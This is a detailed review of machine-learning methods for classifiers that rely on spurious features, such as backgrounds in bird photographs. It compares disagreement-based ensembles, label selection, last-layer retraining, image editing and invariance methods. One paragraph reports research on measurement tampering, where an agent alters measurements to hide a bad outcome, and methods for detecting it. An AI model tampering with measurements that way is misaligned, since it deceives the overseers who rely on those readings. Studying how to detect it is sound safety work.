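Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the mix rate matters. They trained DivDis and D-BAT on the digits and vehicles, varying how often the two conflicted in the unlabelled images. They report this as a "spurious ratio", which is 1 − r. D-BAT did best at r = 1 and DivDis at r = 1/2, as the loss calculations suggest. When r moved away from a method's best value, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Tuning the strength of the penalty or adding classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy.

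Benoit and colleagues also prove a version of this for straight boundaries in the quadrant example, assuming that the first classifier has learned the spurious feature and that DivDis trains its classifiers one at a time. At r = 1, D-BAT's second classifier is the correct one and DivDis's is the diagonal. At r = 1/2, DivDis finds the correct classifier, while D-BAT's second classifier is the exact reverse of the first. That reversed classifier gets every source point wrong, so this part of the result can hold only if the disagreement penalty overrides the source labels.

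Daniels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with six complete-correlation datasets and five mix rates from 0.1 to 1. They scored each method on how well its heads recovered both features. With an assumed minimum mix rate of 0.1, ACE was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflict cases became more common. With an assumed minimum of 0.5, it was best at 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE is also sensitive to the mix rate, though the user can adjust its assumed minimum.

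They then used the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete. Both heads trained on the bird labels.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, assumed minimum 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
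| ACE, assumed minimum 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in classifying the background, where its second head is much more accurate. For birds, its worst-group accuracy is three points higher than DivDis's, but that difference is well within the spread of the DivDis results.

The rival methods also did better in their inventors' own tests. Lee and colleagues report at least 81% worst-group accuracy for DivDis on this dataset, and Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% average accuracy for D-BAT. Part of the difference comes from tuning. Daniels and colleagues chose settings without target labels, which is more realistic. Their procedure gave D-BAT a penalty weight of 0.15, which is 1,500 times the 0.0001 that Pagliardini and colleagues had found best. A weight that large encourages the kind of needless disagreement that D-BAT's inventors warn about.

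D-BAT may also have done poorly because it relies on the first model learning only one feature. If that model uses a mixture of bird and background, training a second model to disagree with it does not isolate either feature. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first model on background labels instead, the second model's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on an AI safety problem called measurement tampering. A model is trained to predict whether an outcome is good, using examples whose measurements haven't been tampered with. In about 10% of the target examples, an agent has interfered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. ACE beat DivDis on both datasets, as expected at such a low mix rate. A method that looks for contradictions between measurements did better still, but it works only if some tampering attempts leave traces.

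This problem is easier than the bird problem in one way. An agent never fakes an outcome that is already good, so the measurements and the truth conflict only when the measurements look good and the truth is bad. ACE can therefore train for that kind of conflict alone. The head that predicts "bad" on those cases must be the one that tracks the truth, so we can choose it without labeling any target examples.

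### Estimating the mix rate

A user of ACE has to set the assumed minimum without knowing the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose trying a range of values and watching the loss on held-out data. ACE averages its target loss over the photographs it picks, so the loss should stay low while there are enough real conflict cases to pick. Once the assumed minimum exceeds the true mix rate, ACE also has to pick matching photographs and the loss rises, as in the last column of the table of losses. The user then keeps the highest value tried before the loss rises.

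The signal was very strong on constructed images and moderately strong on birds and faces. But someone has to decide how large a rise counts. Daniels and colleagues set the cut-off at the 20th percentile of the losses, and they acknowledge that they knew the true rates and the test results when they chose it. The procedure also takes many training runs.

The loss also stays low whenever the heads confidently disagree on enough photographs, whatever they disagree about, and more runs would not solve this problem. If one head has learned the background and the other the weather, the estimate describes how often background and weather conflict. A practitioner who already suspects the background could look at 100 random target photographs and count the conflict cases by eye. At a true rate of 0.1, the count would have a standard error of three percentage points, which is small enough to set ACE's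 minimum or to decide that DivDis is a poor choice.

### Diversity without target data

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train diverse classifiers using source data alone. At each training example, they take the gradient of a classifier's top score with respect to its input features, which shows how the score would change if each feature changed slightly. They then add a penalty for every pair of classifiers:

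penalty = gradient of classifier 1 · gradient of classifier 2.

If one classifier's score depends only on the bird and another's only on the background, their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot product is 0. If both scores depend only on the background, the dot product of their gradients is 1. All the classifiers agree on the source examples, but different gradients make their predictions diverge on inputs farther from those examples. The calculation doesn't use a mix rate, so a wrong mix rate can't affect it.

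The main test used collages of four images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a vehicle or other object. Every image predicts the label in the source data, and each test set scrambles all but one. For each feature, the table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each collection. The DivDis results are from Lee and colleagues. The top row gives the same network's accuracy when only one image predicts the label in the source data.

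| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 classifiers | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Teney and colleagues, 96 classifiers | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

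The 32 ordinary networks all used the digit. Teney and colleagues' method learned to use all four images to some extent, and came closest to the upper limits with 96 classifiers. DivDis needed fewer heads, but it also used unlabelled collages in which the four images varied independently, the mixture that suits it best. Neither method did well on the hardest image.

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information, as when one relies on the left side of a lake and the other on the right. When they tried the gradient penalty with two classifiers on pairs of digits, the classifiers either learned the harder digit poorly or learned it but lost accuracy on the source data. Lee and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 33.4% with two classifiers, about the same as for an ordinary ensemble. The penalty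 also failed on the collages when the classifiers shared most of their weights or when the images had twice the resolution. Using only two classifiers is a harsh test of a method designed for dozens, but practitioners with large photographs are likely to have difficulty with it.

Teney and colleagues argue that ordinary training examples lack the information needed to identify the right classifier, and that supplying it when selecting a finished model is more convenient than attaching it to every training example. They do not claim that the method itself identifies the right classifier.

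### The network matters as well as the penalty

Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC with many combinations of network design and pretraining task. They assumed that someone would always choose the better classifier afterwards, so the results measure only whether training produced a good one. The best network outperformed the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points. With the second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, about the same as random guessing.

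Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not predict which network would work. The network with the best ImageNet score was never the best choice, and the one with the third-best score failed completely with DivDis on both datasets tested.

Training more classifiers does not reliably help. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five, using the second-best networks, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Four heads did better than two on the collages, but this is not really an exception, because the collages contain four separate features by design. Bird photographs contain many features besides the bird, so if the first two classifiers miss the bird, a third and a fourth can easily miss it too.

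Training many classifiers that disagree does not guarantee that any of them will be accurate on the target data. Suppose two target photographs both show waterbirds, and three classifiers label them "land, land", "land, water" and "water, land". Any two of these classifiers agree on at most one photograph, so the set is diverse, yet none gets more than one photograph right. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for larger sets of n photographs, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that pairwise agree on at most half of the photographs, while none has an accuracy above 50%. Real networks do better because their design and pretraining favour some labellings over others.

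The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues used two arbitrary ways of dividing a collection of small images into two classes, both taken from earlier work by Atanov and colleagues. A simple fully connected network learns one division easily, and the other suits a standard image network (ResNet18). Benoit and colleagues built source data in which both divisions agreed with the true label, then trained D-BAT with two different sets of unlabelled images:

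| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| True label always opposite to the first network's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| True label always opposite to ResNet18's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the true label is unrelated to the other network's shortcut. D-BAT's first model learns whichever shortcut suits its design, and the second model succeeds if the true label is the opposite of that shortcut on the unlabelled images. Swapping the unlabelled images reverses which network works, even though the labelled data stay the same. A network that did well on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and a practitioner without target labels has no obvious way to tell.

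### Disagreement over irrelevant features

The bird example has only two features for the heads to use. Real photographs have many more, so the heads may disagree based on something unrelated to the task while still fitting the source labels. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of ACE. Suppose target photographs vary more in brightness than source photographs do. One head could classify every photograph by its background, and the other could do the same except in very dark photographs. Both heads would fit the source labels and disagree confidently on the target data without using any features of the birds.

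Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with feature alignment, so that the network cannot easily distinguish source from target. Alignment might remove the brightness, but it could also interfere with ACE's purpose. The two heads need a shared representation that contains both the bird and the background, and alignment penalises such a representation. Using separate networks would avoid this conflict, though alignment could still make both networks keep the same feature.

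The choice of where classifiers should disagree determines what they learn. *DIVE* (2024) trains several models to rely on different parts of each graph, meaning data made of points and links. As intended, one model shifted towards the spurious parts, and its score for finding the relevant part fell to 0.1. DIVE was the most accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons among methods that did not need to know which setting each example came from.

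*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses satellite and aerial images instead. During training, it blurs a randomly chosen 30% of the images and trains its heads to agree on the clear ones and disagree on the blurred ones. The aim is to recognise unfamiliar inputs by the heads' disagreement on them, and the blurred images are an easy-to-produce substitute for target data. They would be a poor substitute in the bird problem, because blurring a photo of a duck on a lake doesn't change the background the duck appears against.

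## Using a few target labels to choose or retrain a classifier

Disagreement training leaves the user to choose among several classifiers. If the candidates are the bird rule and the background rule, one labelled photograph of a duck in a forest can be enough to choose between them, because only one rule predicts the correct label.

### How many labels it takes to choose

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to pick a DivDis head. In active querying, the program ranks the unlabelled target photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and the head that classifies the most of these correctly is chosen. In random querying, the person labels a random sample of target photographs. The labelling can happen before training because the sample does not depend on the heads, but many of the labelled photographs will be ones on which the heads agree.

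If a share r of the target photographs are conflict cases, n random photographs include none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1 and n = 16, this is 0.185. Perfect bird and background classifiers then tie, and the user has to guess. The next table gives the number of random labels needed for a 95% chance of finding enough conflict cases:

| Mix rate r | At least one conflict case | At least five conflict cases |
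|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 89 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 913 |

With active querying, one and five labels are enough at any of these mix rates, provided the heads have learned the two rules.

Five conflict cases are better than one because labels can be wrong. If each label has a 10% chance of error, relying on a single conflict case gives the wrong rule 10% of the time. A majority vote over three conflict cases is wrong 2.8% of the time, and over five, 0.9%. Wrong labels on matching photographs don't affect the choice, because they count equally against both rules. These figures assume that errors are independent. If the scenery misleads the people labelling the photographs, extra labels from them will not help.

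On the paired digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues found that one actively chosen label was enough to select the better head, while random querying worked with 32 labels.

With two classes, exactly one head is right whenever two heads disagree, so the head that is right in more than half of all disagreements has the higher target accuracy. Active querying can lead to choosing the wrong head, because the photographs with the largest gap between predictions may not be typical disagreements. They could all be unusually dark, for example. Labelling a random sample of the photographs on which the heads predict different classes avoids this bias and still uses no labels on photographs where they agree.

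### The general bound on selection

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of heads. Let Δ be the gap in target error between the best head and the second best. To select the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random target labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head comes out ahead. The formula makes the total chance of any larger deviation at most δ.

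For two heads, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 36 labels. With 64 heads it rises only to 63, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of heads. The gap Δ matters much more, and reducing it to 0.1 raises the bound for two heads to 877 labels. However, choosing the wrong head also does less harm when the gap is small.

The bound is loose for the bird problem. When r = 0.1, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier have an error gap of 0.1, and 29 random labels are enough to separate them with 95% probability if the labels are correct. The bound is much larger because it does not account for the two classifiers agreeing on 90% of the photographs. It also covers only random labels, so it does not show how few active queries could be enough.

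### Looking for conflict cases with a single model

Someone with only one classifier cannot look for photographs on which classifiers disagree. The usual substitute is to label the photographs on which that classifier is least confident, but researchers dispute whether these include the conflict cases.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that uncertainty is a poor way to choose which photographs to label when the model has learned a spurious correlation, because the model is confidently wrong on the conflict cases. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found the opposite on the original Waterbirds. Querying the photographs the model was least confident about heavily oversampled conflict cases and matched the final accuracy of random querying with a fifth of the labels.

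The linear score from the self-training example, a × bird + b × background, shows how both can be right. On clear photographs, the size of the score is a + b if bird and background match and |a − b| if they conflict. If a and b are similar, conflict cases have scores near 0 and can be identified by their low confidence. If a is 0, both sizes equal b, and a duck in a forest gets as confident a prediction as a duck on a lake.

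This fits Tamkin and colleagues' finding that uncertainty querying helped only networks already trained on a large image collection. For networks trained from scratch, it was no better than random querying and sometimes worse. Bird type and background were also much easier to separate with a linear classifier in the pretrained networks' internal features.

The source data in these Waterbirds experiments contained conflict cases. When the correlation is complete, a classifier is more likely to put almost no weight on the bird, so its uncertainty is a less reliable guide. Heads trained to disagree are a better guide because their predictions can differ widely even when both heads are confident.

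### Adding the labels to ordinary training

Simply adding new target labels to the source data and retraining wastes much of their value. Chew and Wang (2026) give two reasons in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*: the new examples are a small part of the total loss, and a large network can memorise them while still using the shortcut for everything else.

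The experiments started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100, so the first batch made up only 2.2% of the training data. About 95% of the examples followed the shortcut. Conflict cases, which go against the shortcut, made up 3.6% of random batches on average, compared with 30% to 54% of batches chosen by three informed methods. Yet on Waterbirds, after all 500 labels were added, accuracy on conflict cases was only 43.8% with random selection and 49.6% with selection based on low confidence.

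Their remedy, called CAML, keeps each new batch separate. In the first round, it minimises

loss on old data + loss on the new batch after a trial training step on the old data.

Ordinary training can reduce the loss on the new photographs by memorising them. The second term penalises parameters if a further step on the old data would worsen predictions on the new photographs. Later rounds do the same with each new batch, and the trial step also takes the earlier batches into account. With the same numbers of labels, CAML raised the two Waterbirds scores to 57.8% and 65.5%. CAML needs extra computation for every batch, and its gains depend on whether the queries include conflict cases.

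### Retraining only the last layer

Another option is to leave most of the network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the source data.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to turn each image into a list of features.
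3. Fit a new last layer, by logistic regression, on a small labelled set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

In the bird problem, the small set contains as many ducks in forests as ducks on lakes, so a last layer that relies on the background no longer fits the labels. But retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so it cannot create a usable feature for the bird if the network has none.

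To find out what the network had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They then tested each network on ordinary photographs, with all four combinations, and on birds against a plain grey background:

| Share of training photographs where bird and background match | Worst group, ordinary photographs | Worst group, grey background |
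|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even when the background was completely correlated with the label, the networks recognised birds almost perfectly once the misleading background was removed. But the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have learned what a waterbird looks like before training on the source data.

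Retraining the last layer worked less consistently in a test without pretraining. Each image paired an easy digit with a harder picture, and the two matched perfectly in the source data. The trained networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer trained on balanced data classified the harder picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse when it was a car or a truck. When just 1% of the source images broke the match, the new last layer could classify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

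On the original benchmarks, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. To get these results, it used balanced subsets of the validation data, with several hundred labels for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that competing methods already use such labels for tuning, and argue that anyone who has them should also use them to improve the model.

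### Choosing needs fewer labels than retraining

Lee and colleagues compared these uses of labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, with budgets from 4 to 128 target labels. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM or DFR with 128. DFR did better than ERM, but even DivDis with random querying needed far fewer labels than either.

Both baselines benefited from how their labelled photographs were selected. Every label added to ERM's training set was for a conflict case, and DFR received a set balanced across all four groups. In practice, someone would have to find those photographs first. But DivDis also trained on about 1,200 unlabelled target photographs, half of them conflict cases, which neither baseline used. The comparison therefore shows how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed, not that four labels contain more information than 128.

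Choosing between two heads takes fewer labels than DFR because there are only two options. DFR uses the labels to learn which features to rely on, and the last layer of the network that Kirichenko and colleagues used for Waterbirds reads 2,048 of them.

Choosing a classifier works only if at least one candidate is good. On Waterbirds-CC, the selection step raised an ordinary ensemble's worst-group accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither of its two networks had learned to rely on the bird.

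Choosing among existing heads can do no better than the best of them, so once the user has found that head, more labels don't help. Retraining can keep improving with more labels. With only four labels, it makes sense to choose a head, but with several hundred, it is worth also retraining the last layer and comparing the results on held-out labels.

### When a few labels are enough in theory

A few target labels can determine what thousands of source labels cannot. Suppose bird, background and label are each +1 or −1, and a classifier predicts the label as a × bird + b × background. Bird and background always match the label in the source data, so those data establish that a + b = 1 but leave a − b undetermined. One correctly labelled waterbird on land gives a − b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. The target label has to determine only a − b, however much else the classifier learned from the source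 data.

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, develop this idea for problems with d input features. Their predictors are linear and they measure squared error. They also assume that the label causes the features, as a disease causes the signs visible in a scan. In their model, a learner with target data alone needs a number of labels proportional to d in the worst case. If the domains differ in only r directions, plentiful source data can settle the rest, and the number of target labels needed grows with r instead. (This r counts directions and has nothing to do with the mix rate.)

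They study three kinds of shift, each with its own method:

| What changes | Starting point | What the target labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden factor affects the features and the label | A predictor that ignores the shifted directions, found from unlabelled data | The shifted directions |
| The relations among a few features | Ordinary regression on the source | A few coefficients |
| How the label shows up in the features | A predictor that uses only what is stable across several source datasets | The unstable directions |

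In simulations with 100 features and a hidden factor acting in five directions, ordinary source regression had an average excess error of 53.6. Feature alignment reduced this to 24.9, and correcting the aligned predictor with 100 target labels, plus another 100 for tuning, reduced it to 0.28. Regression on the 100 target labels alone had an error above 1,000. But the method designed for the third kind of shift had an error of 54.6, so labels help little if the starting point is wrong.

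For users who don't know which shift they face, Ha and Chen propose fine-tuning several candidates and using separate target labels to pick one. The number of labels needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the bound for DivDis heads. In the same simulation, this procedure had an error of 0.43.

The theory does not strictly cover the bird problem, because it requires that no source feature be an exact linear combination of the others. This rules out a bird feature and a background feature that always match. The third method also needs source datasets that differ in the relevant way, and archives don't differ in that way if every waterbird in them is on water. Ha and Chen support the general principle that target labels should be used only to learn what the source data cannot determine, but their results do not show how many labels a deep network would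 need.

### Choosing by what each head looks at

A user with no target labels may still recognise the right head. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the heads' Grad-CAM heat maps. On the digit-and-vehicle images, the heat maps for a single source image were enough to identify the head that used the vehicle, and those for six further images were equally clear.

If the dataset includes boxes or outlines around the objects, a program can do the comparison by measuring how much of each map falls inside them. This requires no target labels, but someone must specify that the bird is what matters, which rules out world 2 of the two-world proof.

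Heat maps work best when the features are in different places. They would help little with the CelebA-CC task that pairs an open mouth with lipstick, because both heads should highlight the mouth. The same problem arises with the colour and shape of a single object. Even for birds, a map that covers both the duck and the nearby water doesn't show which one the head relies on, so it is better to look at several dozen photographs than at one striking example.

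### Referring disagreements to a person

If nobody can tell which head is right, users can keep them all. Daniels and colleagues note that this can give better estimates of uncertainty. In the simplest version, the system answers when the heads agree and refers the case to a person when they don't.

If the bird and background heads are both perfect, every answer the classifier gives is correct in both worlds. This does not contradict the two-world proof, which applies to classifiers that must answer every time. The drawback is a referral rate of r, which may be acceptable at 10% but probably not at 50%.

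Real heads make mistakes, so they disagree more often. Suppose that r = 0.1 and each head misreads its own feature 10% of the time, independently of the other. The heads then disagree on 24% of photographs. If the bird is the true label, about 2.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 10% for the bird head alone.

Referring cases to a person also provides the missing labels. After the person has labeled about five clear conflict cases, the user may know which head to keep and can stop referring cases.

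Both heads may rely on the background. They would then give the same wrong label to a duck in a forest, and nobody would review it. A person should therefore also check a random sample of the photographs on which the heads agree. If 10% of those labels are wrong, checking 29 photographs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

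## Supplying knowledge about which feature matters

Labels on conflict cases can teach a learner that the bird matters and the background doesn't. Someone who already knows this can also build it into training directly, for example by editing photographs or removing part of the network. The two-world proof does not rule these methods out, because the person supplies information that would be false if the label were the background. If the person is wrong, the method will train the network to use the wrong feature.

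### Editing photographs to create conflict cases

If the source has no ducks in forests, an image generator can make some. One can either change the background and keep the label, or change the bird and the label together. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, take the second route:

1. For each class, they tune a new word for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, until the word produces that class's kind of bird.
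2. A segmentation model finds the bird in each training photograph, given a word such as "bird".
3. Stable Diffusion repaints only that region, which turns a waterbird on a lake into a landbird on the same lake.
4. A filter discards bad edits, and the classifier trains again on the original and edited photographs together.

The person supplies this knowledge in step 2, where the word "bird" specifies which part of the image determines the label. If the background determined the label instead, repainting the bird would not change the true label, and every edited photograph would have the wrong label.

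On the original Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.0%, about the same as retraining the last layer on balanced labels. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

Both datasets contain conflict cases, and the method uses them in two places. First, Yazdan Parast and colleagues learn the tuned word from 20 to 40 conflict cases per class. If the segmentation model selects some of the surroundings along with the bird, the generator repaints those too, and it is less likely to add water if the word was learned from ducks in forests. Without the tuned word, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9%.

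The second place is the filter, which keeps an edited photograph only if the original classifier's probability for the old class has dropped below the average for that class. This works if the classifier relies partly on the bird. If it used only the background, its probabilities would barely change when a new bird appeared on the same lake, so the filter would discard the good edits with the bad ones. Under complete correlation, having a person check a sample of the edits would be safer, as would skipping the filter, which lowered performance on Waterbirds by less than two percentage points.

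Some photographs are hard to edit. In a dataset of cats and dogs, the filter discarded 75% of the dog images that the generator had tried to turn into cats, because in many of them the dog was tiny or missing. Hats and bald heads caused similar problems in CelebA.

These edits require someone to know the core feature in advance. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method for users who can't name the shortcut. The method edits images until the classifier's prediction changes, then collects a teacher's feedback on these counterfactual explanations. If adding water to a forest changes the prediction from "landbird" to "waterbird", a teacher who can recognise birds will notice that the bird is the same. The method outperformed the alternatives on five datasets. The teacher's feedback provides much the same information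 as labels on conflict cases, but for generated images instead of target ones.

### Pairs that should get the same answer

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, test their method on training data in which the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label. The user supplies pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same duck pasted onto a lake and onto a forest floor. Training then penalises the network for treating the two images differently.

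The comparison uses the rationale, which is Surner and colleagues' term for the list of each internal feature's activation multiplied by its weight in the last layer. In the simple score used earlier, a × bird + b × background, the rationale has two entries, a × bird and b × background. Changing the background from +1 to −1 changes only the second entry, by 2b. The penalty on this distance therefore pushes b towards 0 without affecting a. A second penalty keeps the rationales of different classes at least a fixed margin apart. Without it, a network that produced the same rationale for every input would make the first penalty zero.

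Each round of training first reduces these penalties, then reduces the ordinary loss on the source labels. If too many pairs still get two different predictions, the method scales the second step's gradient down to a fraction α of the length of the first's. Even if the two gradients point in opposite directions, a fraction 1 − α of the first step remains. Surner and colleagues use this to prove that the penalties keep falling while the scaling is on, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

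The scaling is essential. Without it, training with the ordinary and pair losses gave 33.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100, which, like Waterbirds-CC, has no conflict cases in its training data. With α = 0.1, the method reached 86.3%. Surner and colleagues set the threshold for "too many pairs" to zero on this dataset, so the scaling was always applied.

They also ran the task in reverse, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature. The table compares their method with two others that use knowledge about which part of the image matters. EPG penalises a network for relying on pixels outside a given box, and GALS guides the network's attention with a text description.

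| Method | Knowledge supplied | Worst group, label is the bird | Worst group, label is the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 37.9% | 62.7% |
| EPG, best version on birds | Boxes | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| GALS | Words | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 124 pairs | 86.3% | 86.7% |

The pair method's average errors were 10.5% and 7.0%. Their sum, 17.5%, is well below the 50% minimum that the two-world proof sets for methods without extra information. The pairs provide that information, since the bird task and the background task used different pairs. But Surner and colleagues also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation photographs, so those labels provided information too.

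Few pairs are enough, since worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. However, each pair includes a bird whose label the user knows, on a background that conflicts with that label, so the 124 pairs contain 124 labeled artificial conflict cases. The comparison does not include a network trained on these cases as ordinary examples, or one whose last layer was retrained on them, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires the special training procedure.

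One way pairs can be wrong is by differing in more than the spurious feature. Surner and colleagues tested the effect of this on coloured digits, where label noise limits accuracy to 75% and ERM scores 16.1%. Accuracy was 72.8% with the same digit in two colours, 67.2% with two similar images of a digit, and 62.6% with two random images of it, so even careless pairs helped a great deal.

Faces were harder to edit. Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's gender while keeping the hair colour, but some edits also changed the hair or accessories. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but remained below the 88.9% that group DRO achieves with group labels.

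The user can also supply pairs that vary the wrong feature. If the label is the bird but the pairs have the same background and different birds, the network will learn to ignore birds. The success of the reversed task suggests that it would learn this very well.

### Several training environments

A user who can't say which feature is spurious may still know that the data come from several places, and expect the core feature to predict the label in the same way everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this assumption. It splits the network into a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the objective as

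minimise the average over environments of R_e(w, Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Without the constraint, this is ERM on the pooled data. The constraint rules out a representation if different environments would need different classifiers on top of it.

The best-known demonstration, described in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021), uses coloured digits. The label depends on the digit but is wrong 25% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. ERM relies on colour and scores 17.1% on the test images. IRM scores 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a network given only grey images.

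Colour was a better predictor than the digit in both training environments, but IRM could reject it because its reliability varied. If the background predicts the label perfectly in every environment, its reliability doesn't vary, so IRM can't reject it on that basis. The next table illustrates this with two bird archives of equal size and balanced classes. It covers only classifiers that use one feature, with a loss that scores predicted probabilities. In the noisy rows, a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong for the bird, and the background matches the recorded label.

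| Background matches label in | Label noise | P(label 1 given water) | P(label 1 given waterbird) | ERM prefers | IRM prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | None | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 100% and 90% | None | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 1 | Bird | Bird |
| 100% and 100% | 25% | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Background | Background |
| 100% and 90% | 25% | 1 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Background | Bird |

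In the first row, both features have zero error and satisfy the constraint, so they are equally good under IRM's objective. With noisy labels and no variation, IRM selects the background because it has the lower loss.

In the second row, the 90% archive breaks the tie for both IRM and ERM, because the background rule now misclassifies 5% of the pooled photographs and the bird rule misclassifies none. The useful information comes from the labelled photographs in which bird and background conflict. Knowing which archive each photograph came from adds nothing in principle. The last row is the only one in which IRM chooses the bird and ERM doesn't. The background rule disagrees with 5% of the labels there and the bird rule with 25%, so ERM chooses the background. IRM chooses the bird because the relationship between a water background and the label changes from one archive to the other.

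This matches Ahuja and colleagues' results on two versions of the coloured digits. IRM beat ERM by about 50 percentage points when the labels were noisy. When the digit fully determined the label, IRM did no better than ERM, and both failed. Most datasets with human labels resemble the second version, because people usually label the object itself.

Arjovsky discusses the same limitation. If each image has a fixed label, a representation that keeps the whole image already satisfies the constraint wherever the environments overlap. With shared support, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM would find the right rule. Arjovsky suspects that real networks fail mainly because they have more parameters than examples, so simplicity bias determines what they learn. If the environments don't overlap, matching their best classifiers makes little sense without an assumption about how a classifier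 extends from one region to another, such as linearity.

More environments do not necessarily help. Ahuja and colleagues describe a case with clean labels in which the background matches the bird with a different probability in each environment. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" if

bird + 0.5 × background > 0.75,

where both features are 0 or 1. It is correct for all four combinations, so it has zero error in every environment, however many there are. But if the background feature reaches 2 in a photograph of open ocean, a landbird there scores 1 and the classifier calls it a waterbird. IRM with the zero-one loss accepts this classifier as readily as one that ignores the background.

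Their remedy adds a penalty on the amount of information in the representation, which favours dropping the background if the bird is enough to predict the label. Under complete correlation, this penalty would also fail to favour one feature over the other. The bird and the background each take one bit to record, so dropping either one lowers the penalty by the same amount.

A network can also satisfy the constraint on its training environments alone. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all training inputs, so its IRM penalty is tiny, but behaves like ERM on other inputs. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that most of the multi-environment methods they tested on coloured digits learned representations that looked the same across training environments but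 not in the test one. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, making the representations more alike across all hospitals made them less useful for unseen hospitals.

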